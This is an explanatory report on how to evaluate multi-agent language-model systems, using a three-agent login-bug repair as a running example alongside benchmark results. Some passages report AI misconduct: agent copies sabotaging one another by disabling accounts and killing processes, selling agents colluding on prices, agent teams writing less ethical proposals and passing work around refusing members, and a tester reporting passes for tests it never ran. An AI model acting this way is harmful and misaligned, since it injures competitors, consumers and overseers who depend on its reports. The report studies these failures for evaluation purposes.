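# Evaluating multi-agent language-model systems: task success, process, social outcomes and robustness

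## What a multi-agent language-model system is and what can be measured about it

A multi-agent language-model system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes again. A language model alone only takes in text and returns text. Developers build multi-agent systems to write software, analyse company accounts or search the web. Researchers also have agents bargain, argue and stand in for people in social-science experiments. The builders of a system have to decide what counts as a good outcome and how to measure it. These choices depend on the system's purpose, so measures that suit agents that write software may be useless for agents that simulate a town.

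The running example is a website that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, works through a similar bug with one agent making the repair. In our version, three agents make the repair. A planner reads the bug report and divides the work, a coder edits the source files, and a tester runs the program and reports what breaks. This division is common, and Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of how agents reason, describe much the same pattern as manager, worker and critic.

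An episode is one complete attempt at the repair, from the bug report to the moment the team stops. The trace is the full record of that episode, including every message, action and observation. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its trace by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, in the login repair, the tester may report that all tests pass, but some may fail when somebody runs them on the files the team left behind.

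Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments often shorter than a word. A token budget caps how many tokens a system may process in an episode, and it roughly measures how much computation the system may use. The budget matters for groups because each briefing uses tokens both when one agent writes it and when another reads it. A fair test of the three-agent team therefore needs a single-agent baseline, in which one agent gets the same bug, tools and token budget as the team.

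### The formal description

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, needed an exact notation for their controlled comparison of five architectures. They write an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

where A is the set of agents, E the environment, C the communication topology and Ω the orchestration policy. If A has one member, the system is a single-agent system.

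Each agent in A has a reasoning policy (usually the language model), a set of possible actions (the tools it can call), a memory, and a decision function π that maps its history to its next action. At step t the agent with history h(t) does the following:

α(t) = π(h(t)),  o(t) = E(α(t)),  h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (α(t), o(t))

The coder consults everything it has done and seen so far and picks an action α, such as opening the file that handles logins. The environment returns an observation o, which in this case is the text of the file. The system appends both to the coder's history (the sign ⊕ means "append") and the loop starts again. When the history exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, the system truncates it, so late in a long episode the coder may no longer have access to the original bug report. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the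 loop into smaller steps: retrieval from memory, reasoning, planning, choice of action, use of a tool and updating of memory. The smaller steps help with diagnosis, because a coder can make the same bad edit whether it has lost the plan or misread it.

Kim and colleagues count agents by the number of separate loops in which reasoning happens. An agent that writes code, criticises it and revises it in a single loop is still one agent. The planner, coder and tester count as three, even though they could all run on the same model, because each has its own loop and its own history, and learns what the others know only through messages or the files.

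The environment E comprises the files, the test runner and whatever else the agents can touch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System*, divide it into tools, rules and interfaces for intervention from outside, such as a way for a human to halt the run. The formula above is a little too simple for a group, however, because it makes an agent's observation depend on that agent's action alone. What the tester sees when it runs the program depends on what the coder saved a minute earlier. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, use a fuller description, in which the environment responds to all the agents at once:

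p : S × A → Δ(S × O)

Here S is the set of possible states of the world (no longer the whole system), A is the set of joint actions, with one action for each agent, and O is the set of joint observations. Given a state and a joint action, p yields a probability distribution, Δ, over the next state and what each agent observes. This description does not include a reward. The rules of the world are separate from the standard for doing well in it, so an evaluator can apply several standards to the same world.

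The topology C lists who may send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues use four patterns for groups of agents. In an independent system, each agent reports to an aggregator and receives no messages from its peers. In a centralised system, or star, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and combines their results. In a decentralised system, every agent can write to every other, so three agents have six one-way links. A hybrid system is a star with some added links between peers. *MultiAgentBench* (2025), a set of tests for collaborating and competing agents, also supports chains and trees. If the login repair uses a strict chain from planner to coder to tester, the tester cannot report a fault back to the coder. In a star with the planner at the centre, the tester can report it through the planner, but the planner may shorten the report before passing it on.

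Agents can also influence each other outside these links. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a project that trains a model on rewards for the whole group, the agents post their results on a message board and build on what they find there. The board is both part of the environment and a communication channel, so a trace that kept only direct messages would miss most of the agents' communication.

The remaining component is the orchestration policy Ω, the rules by which the group turns separate efforts into one result. In Kim and colleagues' account, it determines how to combine the agents' outputs, whether the orchestrator can override the other agents, whether memory persists between rounds, and what ends the episode. A group can have such a policy without an orchestrator, as when three agents debate until they agree. In the bug report example, Ω determines whether the planner may close the report while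 the tester still objects, regardless of how good the tester is.

### Scoring one agent, a team or a population

A score can describe one agent, its team, or a population of agents or teams. An agent and its team can easily get different scores. If the coder repairs the login page with its first edit and the tester writes that everything looks fine without running anything, the team has succeeded despite the tester's failure. In another episode, the tester might find that the page still accepts a missing password and report this precisely, only for the planner to overrule it and close the task. The tester has then done its job well, but the team has failed.

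Some failures are visible only across a population of teams. Suppose a thousand companies run the same three-agent team, and every team pastes in the same few lines of code with the same undiscovered flaw. Each repair passes its tests, but one attack now works on a thousand websites. Inspecting a single team's trace would not reveal the problem, because nothing in it went wrong by the team's own standard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among similar agents as one of the risks that arise from networks of them. Interaction between agents can also change the result directly. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali, 2026) reports that when a minority of agents in a population always advocated one decision, alerts that an isolated agent judged almost identically could lead to sharply different collective outcomes.

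A score assigned to one agent may measure what a group did. In the contest that Smith and colleagues ran in 2024, the tested agent's score was based on the proportion of all agents present that played cooperative strategies. The evaluators can credit this score to one agent because they fix the background agents' strategies in advance and test the agent both alone among them and in the majority, with a few of them mixed in. Without this control, the score would reflect the other agents' behavior as much as the tested agent's. *Avalon-M1* instead rewards the group as a whole, which avoids dividing the credit but does not evaluate any individual agent.

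### Four families of measures

The things worth measuring about a group fall into four families. The table puts one question from each to the login repair.

| Family | Question about the login repair | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Does the program now refuse empty and missing passwords, with everything else still working? | The final state of the files |
| Process | Did the tester's findings reach the coder, and how much of the team's activity served the repair? | The trace |
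| Social | How evenly did the three share the work, and the say over when to stop? | The trace, with each message and action credited to an agent |
| Robustness | How much less often does the repair succeed if the tester reports passes for tests it never ran? | Two sets of episodes, with and without the fault |

Robustness is the odd one out, since no single episode contains it. An evaluator has to damage something on purpose and compare.

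Anthropic's worked example combines measures from different families. For the password bug, it evaluates the result with tests that empty and null passwords are rejected, an automatic check of the code for known faults, a language model's grade of code quality against a rubric, and a check that the security log recorded the blocked attempt. It evaluates the process by requiring that the agent opened the relevant files and ran the tests, and by counting turns, tool calls and tokens. An evaluator may require every check to pass or may compare a weighted sum of the scores with a threshold. With a weighted sum, good process scores can partly offset a poor repair, and the total alone does not show whether this has happened.

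Efficiency is hard to place in any such scheme. It appears here under process because token counts come from the trace. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, separates efficiency from process quality, which it defines as whether someone can inspect the run, recover from its errors and find evidence for its steps. This separation has some merit, because a run that uses few tokens can still be hard to follow.

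All four families already appear in *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of language models as agents. Its short passage on evaluation mentions goals reached, teamwork and social dynamics, resilience to faulty or malicious members, and token use. In practice, however, tests of agents in social settings still often reduce the interaction to overall success or a judge's preferences, according to *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026). *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) defines measures for groups, such as delegation accuracy (the share of subtasks that go to the right agent), but its first version does not put them into operation.

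Keeping the families apart also takes care. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 3 to 20 agents with different skills on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. Because a task can succeed while one agent does all the work and the others idle, they report both the success rate and the fraction of all actions that contributed to success. In one crafting task, 12 of 27 actions contributed. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 52.0 percent of tasks with an average fraction of 0.320, which Shu and colleagues interpret to mean that less than a third of what the agents did contributed.

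But they set the fraction to zero for every failed task. If the average covers all tasks, as that rule implies, dividing it by the success rate gives the average fraction for successful tasks alone, which is about 0.62. The same division gives between 0.57 and 0.65 for the other three models, even DeepSeek R1-70B, which succeeded in only 20 percent of tasks. Most of the difference between the models on this process measure therefore comes from their difference in task success, which the success rate already measures.

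### What success means in different kinds of group

The planner, the coder and the tester share a goal. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for cases where agents with a common goal fail to work together, and "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, fail to cooperate. They use "collusion" for cases where agents cooperate when they ought to compete, as in markets. A measure that rewards agreement would give the highest score to two pricing agents that had agreed to overcharge everyone. The kind of group also depends on the interests of whoever provides the agents. If three contractors supplied the planner, the coder and the tester, and each was paid by the token, the login team would have a conflict of interest even though its code was the same.

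Groups that simulate people are judged by a different standard, which is how closely they resemble people. A public-goods game shows the difference. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) gave language models a version in which four agents each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives each agent 0.4 points. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 0.4 × 80 = 32 points; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. An agent does best by contributing nothing while the other three contribute everything, which leaves it with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 points and the others with 24.

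Suppose four agents contribute everything in all ten rounds. They succeed as a team with a common goal, since no other play yields a larger total. The owner of any one agent might object that it gave up 12 points a round, though holding back could have lost it the others' cooperation later. The group fails as a simulation of people, because human players start by contributing about half their points and give less as the game goes on. Bin Tareaf judges eleven models by this human pattern. Eight came close enough to the human figure in the first round, but none matched human contributions at the end of the game.

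Much work on simulated societies has applied a weaker test, believability, which means whether human or machine judges find the behaviour convincing. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on this test. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) objects that the evidence is often a handful of selected transcripts, with little attention to how much the results vary between runs. Convincing behaviour is some evidence about an individual agent but hardly any about a society, because every member could be convincing while their contributions to a shared pool rose over ten rounds instead of falling, as they typically do among human players.

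Believable characters can be enough when the purpose of a system is storytelling. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between people who build groups of agents to compare AI systems, to tell stories or to model the world, and argue that no single scenario can serve all these purposes equally well. Sotopia is meant to compare agents, but believability is one of the seven dimensions on which it scores role-played social encounters, so an agent can gain marks both for playing its character well and for what it achieves.

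## Why scores for single agents do not predict how groups behave

Most tests of language-model agents involve one agent at a time. Hammond and colleagues object that developers build and test these systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to interact. There are several reasons to think scores from isolated tests are a poor guide to how groups behave. An agent's result depends on its partners. Agents in a group rarely all have the same information, and their errors can spread or coincide. Groups can also develop patterns of behavior that no member shows when tested alone.

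### An agent's result depends on its partners

Suppose companies A, B and C each sell an agent that repairs the login page in 80 of 100 episodes when it works alone. An evaluator has the agents work in pairs, one as coder and one as tester, and swaps the roles halfway through. The table gives invented results, in successes per 100 episodes.

| | With A | With B | With C | Average with strangers |
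|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Agent B | 30 | 70 | 65 | 47.5 |
| Agent C | 40 | 65 | 60 | 52.5 |

The diagonal (90, 70, 60) is self-play, in which an agent works with a copy of itself. The other cells are cross-play, in which the partners differ. Agent A is the best of the three in self-play and the worst in cross-play, and C is the reverse. This could easily happen if, for example, A reports a failed test in a comment at the top of the source file instead of in a message. A copy of A looks for the comment there, while B and C wait for a message that A never sends. This habit doesn't show in A's solo score, because an agent working alone has no partner to report to.

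Which agent is better depends on which partners it will meet. If a share s of an agent's partners are copies of itself, A's expected success rate is 90s + 35(1 − s) percent and C's is 60s + 52.5(1 − s) percent. A does better only if s is above 17.5/47.5, or about 37 percent. A company that runs both sides of every exchange would do better with A, and one whose agent mostly deals with other firms' agents would do better with C. If they chose by self-play scores, both companies would buy A. Scores from real evaluations can also depend on the partner, as Sotopia's do.

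### Split information and shared errors

A single agent with the whole bug report and all the test results has all the information it needs. In a group, one agent may have to notice that a fact matters and pass it on, and another has to believe it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this, known in psychology as a hidden profile. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, but the facts that only individual members hold should outweigh them.

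One agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it ran on. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 reached a majority for the right option in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. Groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from a single coin toss for the whole group. The solo scores on this task were all near 100 percent, so they did not predict which model's groups would succeed.

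A group's accuracy also depends on how its agents' errors combine. If three agents work in a chain, each is right 95 percent of the time and none corrects an earlier mistake, the result is right in about 86 percent of episodes (0.95³). If three agents vote instead, each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 97 percent of cases. If they always err on the same cases, voting is no more accurate than using one agent and costs more to run.

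Agents that run on the same model often make the same choices, which can cause failures when they work as a group. When Anthropic started 30 of them at once on a programming project, 18 created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they soon flooded it with programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single agent doing this would probably have got its jobs through. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, expect such failures even where one organisation controls every agent, and caution that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

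### Conventions without a leader

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a group can have a preference its members seem to lack. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In the naming game, 24 agents running on the same model meet in random pairs, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent has a record of its last five encounters. The prompt does not mention a wider population, and no reward depends on agreement across it.

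Populations on all four models nevertheless settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds on three of the models. Since the letters are interchangeable, each should have won about equally often, but some won far more than others. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and compared the letters agents chose when their memory was empty to the letter whole populations settled on. They then took populations that had settled on one letter and added committed agents, which always play the other.

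| Model | First choices for M, empty memory | Populations settling on M, of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the three Llama results. The Claude result is weaker evidence, because fair coin flips would split 40 populations at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

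The bias comes from how agents respond to their past encounters. After a match, an agent nearly always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switches to its partner's. This treats Q and M alike, but by the third encounter agents favor M. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed with M and then with Q returns to M 85 percent of the time, while one that has failed with Q and then with M returns to Q only 45 percent of the time. Other agents therefore meet M more often, match on it more often and keep it.

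In a sense, each agent already had the bias, and an evaluator could have found it by giving one agent the right two encounters to remember. But it is hard to know which memories to try. With two letters, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories of five encounters. With ten letters, there are 100⁵, or ten billion. Which of these occur depends on what everyone else in the population does. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that a forecast for Llama 3.1 based on agents' behaviour in the second encounter would have picked Q, the wrong letter.

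Populations also differ in how they respond to committed agents, and first choices do not predict these differences. One committed agent among 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 population from Q to M. Moving Llama 2 from M to Q took 16 of 24, a majority, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25 percent. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 population was larger and its agents had a shorter memory, and the researchers ran each of those experiments only three times.

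Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models, when asked, describe a game against one opponent and recommend sticking with the first letter that works. If agents did this, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population would never agree. An agent following a memorised script would also have ignored the committed minorities. The reply does not rule out that training data influences play, but it is hard to see why anything the models have absorbed about naming games would favour M over Q only once a game is under way.

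Groups can also behave differently from their members when a choice has moral weight, which a choice between two letters does not. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Ten of the tasks were modelled on cases where a US regulator had taken action against a company, and in these the team acted as a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored higher than the single agent's on business value but 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale based on Anthropic's published rules for its models.

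Some of the difference is because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns full marks for ethics. Excluding refusals, the difference is 2.27 points. Refusals also have less effect in a team. When some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and gave their work to agents who were still willing, so the client still got its proposal. An LLM judge scored ethics, but human raters who marked 74 proposals without knowing their origin found the same difference. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way.

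### Two coding agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how much worse coding agents perform when they work together than when one works alone. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task consists of two features that can coexist but usually require changes to overlapping code. In the paired setting, each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the program. The two agents can exchange messages at any time but cannot see each other's files. The evaluators then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. In the solo setting, one agent builds both features.

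| Model | Solo success | Paired success | Share of solo successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Across all five models, pairs completed 46 percent fewer tasks than single agents. The loss is 41 percent if every level of difficulty counts equally, and the paper's abstract reports 30 percent. In a small trial on 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

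The agents used up to a fifth of their actions to message each other. The messages reduced the number of conflicting edits, but pairs that could send them succeeded no more often than pairs that could not. One failed pair exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit, but never confirmed whether a new option should be on or off by default. One agent set it to off, and the other reported it as on.

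Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed traces to find the causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other acted as if that work did not exist. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised, or made promises its partner could not check. In the remaining 26 percent, communication broke down, for example when questions got no answer. A solo agent avoids these problems because it can open the file and look. Part of the loss therefore comes from the separate workspaces, and a team whose members can inspect each other's files might lose less.

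### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The two agents in CooperBench share a goal, so every failure there is what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. Their other two categories of failure are conflict between agents with different goals and collusion between agents that should be competing.

Competent, obedient agents can still end up fighting if their owners' interests clash. Anthropic set up such a clash by giving three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The job is routine for one agent, but when three worked on it, copies of every model tested soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other, disabling accounts and running scripts that shut down the other agents' processes.

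Anthropic also had three to eight agents with identical costs sell the same product, and instructed each to maximise its own profit. Agents that could message each other privately explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a private channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. This behaviour could not have been observed by testing one agent alone, because a lone seller has no competitor to collude with.

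Researchers have studied the three kinds of failure unevenly. A 2025 review that began with 500 Google Scholar results identified 32 papers that evaluate groups of language-model agents. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, about half covered conflict and only 5 covered collusion, with some papers counted more than once. All five collusion papers used party games, such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which players belong to secret teams and the rules invite them to deceive. Playing these games well shows that an agent could collude, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent would collude when setting prices. The search was not exhaustive and one person sorted the papers, but those limits alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 26 to 5. Because most of the papers measure miscoordination, most of the tests reward the ability to coordinate, which agents also need in order to collude.

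### What single-agent scores do predict

Single-agent scores are still informative. The five models in CooperBench rank in the same order whether they work alone or in pairs, so the model with the best solo score was also the best in pairs. Anthropic also found that groups did better on the hidden-profile test when their model was more capable. Solo scores are a poorer guide to how much a model's performance drops when it works with another agent. MiniMax-M2 ranked third of the five when working alone but lost the largest share of its successes in pairs, while the weakest model lost the smallest share, perhaps because it had few successes to begin with.

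Evaluators can also test a single agent for some of the skills that groups need by scripting its partners. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes and made similar decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. An agent that fails this test will probably believe liars in a real group too. Passing is weaker evidence that an agent would resist them, because a scripted scout does not change its story when the agent stops believing it. Evaluators can test some prerequisites of collusion, such as the ability to plan the sabotage of a research project, without any partners.

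More recent models seem to coordinate better. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, few of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared program. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview most did, but largely because the agents rarely edited each other's files. Sonnet 5, the most recent model, was the only one whose agents worked on shared files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. The CooperBench losses were measured on models from 2025, so they may overstate how much pairs lose now.

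Greater ability does not determine how agents will treat each other. When three agents had to rewrite the same program, 98 percent of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate does not simply rise with other capabilities, and that more capable agents can take forceful action sooner.

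The effect of group size is also hard to predict from a single agent. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a follow-up to the naming-game work, reports that size changes the outcome in a non-linear way that differs between models. Above a critical size, however, equations for the average agent predict a population's final state. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) models how an opinion spreads using two fitted numbers, the strength of the majority's influence and the agents' own bias. From 20 agents to 500, the majority's influence stayed level or rose slightly and the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups were at least as easy to tip into an opinion their members did not favour. Large populations of similar agents may therefore be easier to predict than small teams, provided somebody has measured how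 one agent responds to a majority. The planner, coder and tester are only three agents and have different jobs, so they still need to be run together to find out how they perform as a team.

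## Task success, and the comparison with one agent at equal cost

Suppose the planner, coder and tester repair the login page in 70 of 100 episodes. Whether this is good depends on what the evaluator accepts as a repair and how often a single agent would succeed with the same resources. If one agent repairs the page in 75 episodes at a third of the cost, there is no reason to use the team.

### How evaluators score success

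When a task produces a definite result, evaluators can check the final state of the environment. In PlanCraft, a set of crafting puzzles from the game Minecraft, they check whether the agent has made the required object. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, they run each project's tests on the repaired code. Written answers are harder to score. Finance Agent contains questions that would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes to answer, and graders score the responses using rubrics that experts provided. In many question-answering tests, an LLM judge compares the answer with a reference.

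A check of the final state misses anything an agent does that doesn't change that state. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested agents on τ²-bench, where they serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company under a written policy. The airline score depends mainly on the final state of the database. When an LLM judge reviewed 415 airline conversations that single agents had passed, it found 27 in which the agent had done or offered something the policy forbids. An agent that does nothing can also pass a state check, because the right response to some requests is to refuse them and leave the database unchanged.

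Partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a total failure. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for 48 tasks in business operations and software engineering. The progress score is the average fraction of a task's goals that a system achieves. The resolved rate is the share of tasks in which the system achieves every goal and damages nothing it should have left alone. In one task, 48 households each need a flat, a settled account, an appointment to collect keys and matching documents. When the evaluators changed a flat in a correct solution without updating the documents, the progress score fell to 75 percent. When they altered some existing error information in a software task, the progress score stayed at 100 percent, but the task no longer counted as resolved. A system can therefore get a high progress score despite causing damage that would make the result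 unusable.

### What counts as the same budget

A group can use more of one resource than a single agent and less of another. The table gives invented figures for one login repair, assuming prices of $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The team saves time because the tester writes tests while the coder edits.

| Measure of cost | One agent | Team of three | Team's cost as a multiple |
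|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 20 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Reasoning tokens | 6,000 | 7,500 | 1.25 |
| All tokens written | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| All tokens read and written | 310,000 | 915,000 | 2.95 |
| Money | $0.40 | $1.05 | 2.6 |
| Elapsed time | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.6 |

Turns, or iterations of the agent's loop, are easy to count, but a one-line reply counts as much as a long plan. Reasoning tokens, which a model writes for itself before it answers, come closer to measuring how much a system thinks, but they leave out the messages between agents and the computation needed to read them. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that systems given the same token allowance may not use the same amount. With 1,000 reasoning tokens available, a single agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 300 on average, and a group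 wrote about twice as many.

Yang and Shi limited the total number of tokens a system writes, including messages and tool calls. In their pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so if the limit had also covered reading, the group would have used most of it rereading the same instructions. Counting only written tokens is reasonable for a study of how best to organise agents. A company deciding what to buy would want to count the rereading too, since it has to pay for it. Chen and colleagues include it, with a limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens per task.

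Measuring cost in money weights the text a model reads and writes by price, but prices change, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Ignoring this discount would have overstated the cost of one of Yang and Shi's agents by 42 percent. Measuring elapsed time favours groups whose agents can work in parallel, but only if the hardware allows it. On a laptop that handled one request at a time, a group took about 30 hours to run 150 telephone-company episodes, while a single agent took under 6.

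The single agent also needs a sensible way to use a large budget. For example, it could make five attempts and choose the most common answer, rather than stop after one and waste the remaining tokens. Yang and Shi report that Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed groups of agents mostly did worse than this method, at up to ten times the cost.

### Financial analysis and sequential planning

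The largest controlled comparison is by Kim and colleagues, whose formal notation this report uses. The April 2026 version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each pairing a model with one of five architectures on one of six benchmarks. The models date mostly from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the average success rate of one agent and the relative change in that rate for the best and worst of the four group architectures.

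| Benchmark | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
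| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On average, groups did 0.3 percent worse than one agent, but results varied widely between domains. Success rose by 28 percentage points in finance (from 34.9 to 63.1 percent) and fell by 40 in planning (from 56.8 to 17.0 percent). The loss in planning was larger in percentage points, although the gain in finance was larger as a relative change.

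The traces suggest why the two tasks differ. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. This takes three turns, and each depends on the one before. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a useful job.

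In a finance task, the single agent searched the web for news of a merger, opened some company filings and then followed one lead after another, so its research was too narrow. In the centralised group, one agent read news and regulatory material, another read filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. These agents could work without waiting for one another, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

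Kim and colleagues conclude that a group helps when a task divides into parts that agents can do separately. This is plausible, but they did not vary divisibility while holding the rest of a task constant, and finance and crafting differ in many other ways. They rate the two tasks as almost equally complex (0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1) and infer that complexity alone does not explain the results. However, the ratings partly reflect how badly groups did on each task, so they are not independent evidence.

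The 70 percent loss also came from an unusually weak design, in which an aggregator joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The best group's 39.1 percent loss is a fairer measure of how unsuitable these groups were for planning.

### Overhead, efficiency and error amplification

Kim and colleagues define several measures relative to the single agent. If T is the average number of turns and P the success rate, then

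overhead = (T_group − T_single) / T_single

coordination efficiency = P_group / (T_group / T_single)

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised group took 27.7, an overhead of 285 percent. Their success rates across the six benchmarks were almost identical, at 46.6 and 46.3 percent. Dividing each success rate by the number of turns relative to the single agent gives an efficiency of 0.466 for the single agent and 0.120 for the centralised group. The hybrid groups had the highest overhead, 515 percent, and an efficiency of 0.074.

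Task-level error amplification compares failure rates:

A_task = (1 − P_group) / (1 − P_single)

For centralised groups in finance, the amplification is (1 − 0.631)/(1 − 0.349) = 0.369/0.651, or 0.57, so these groups failed a little more than half as often as one agent. For independent groups in planning, it is (1 − 0.170)/(1 − 0.568) = 0.830/0.432, or 1.92, so they failed almost twice as often. The measure is very sensitive when the single agent rarely fails. A fall from 95 to 90 percent success would give an amplification of 2, slightly more than in planning, where success fell from 56.8 to 17.0 percent.

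Trace-level error amplification is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Its value is 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. These figures are easy to misread as error rates. Independent groups failed in 63.0 percent of tasks on average and single agents in 53.4 percent, a ratio of 1.18. It is also unclear what the 17.2 represents, since agents in an independent group do not communicate and Kim and colleagues attribute no coordination failures to them in their own classification of errors.

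### How well the study holds up

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and the measures above. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37 percent of the variation in configurations left out of the fit. A simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full equation has 16 more terms, but its R² is only 0.013 higher and varied between cross-validation rounds with a standard deviation of 0.170. The simpler equation also has a better Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra terms.

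Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant direct effect of overhead (p = 0.61) or trace-level error amplification (p = 0.66). Both could still be harmful, because the analysis used the same value of each measure for an architecture on all six benchmarks, and five architectures are too few to separate the effect of overhead from that of other differences between them.

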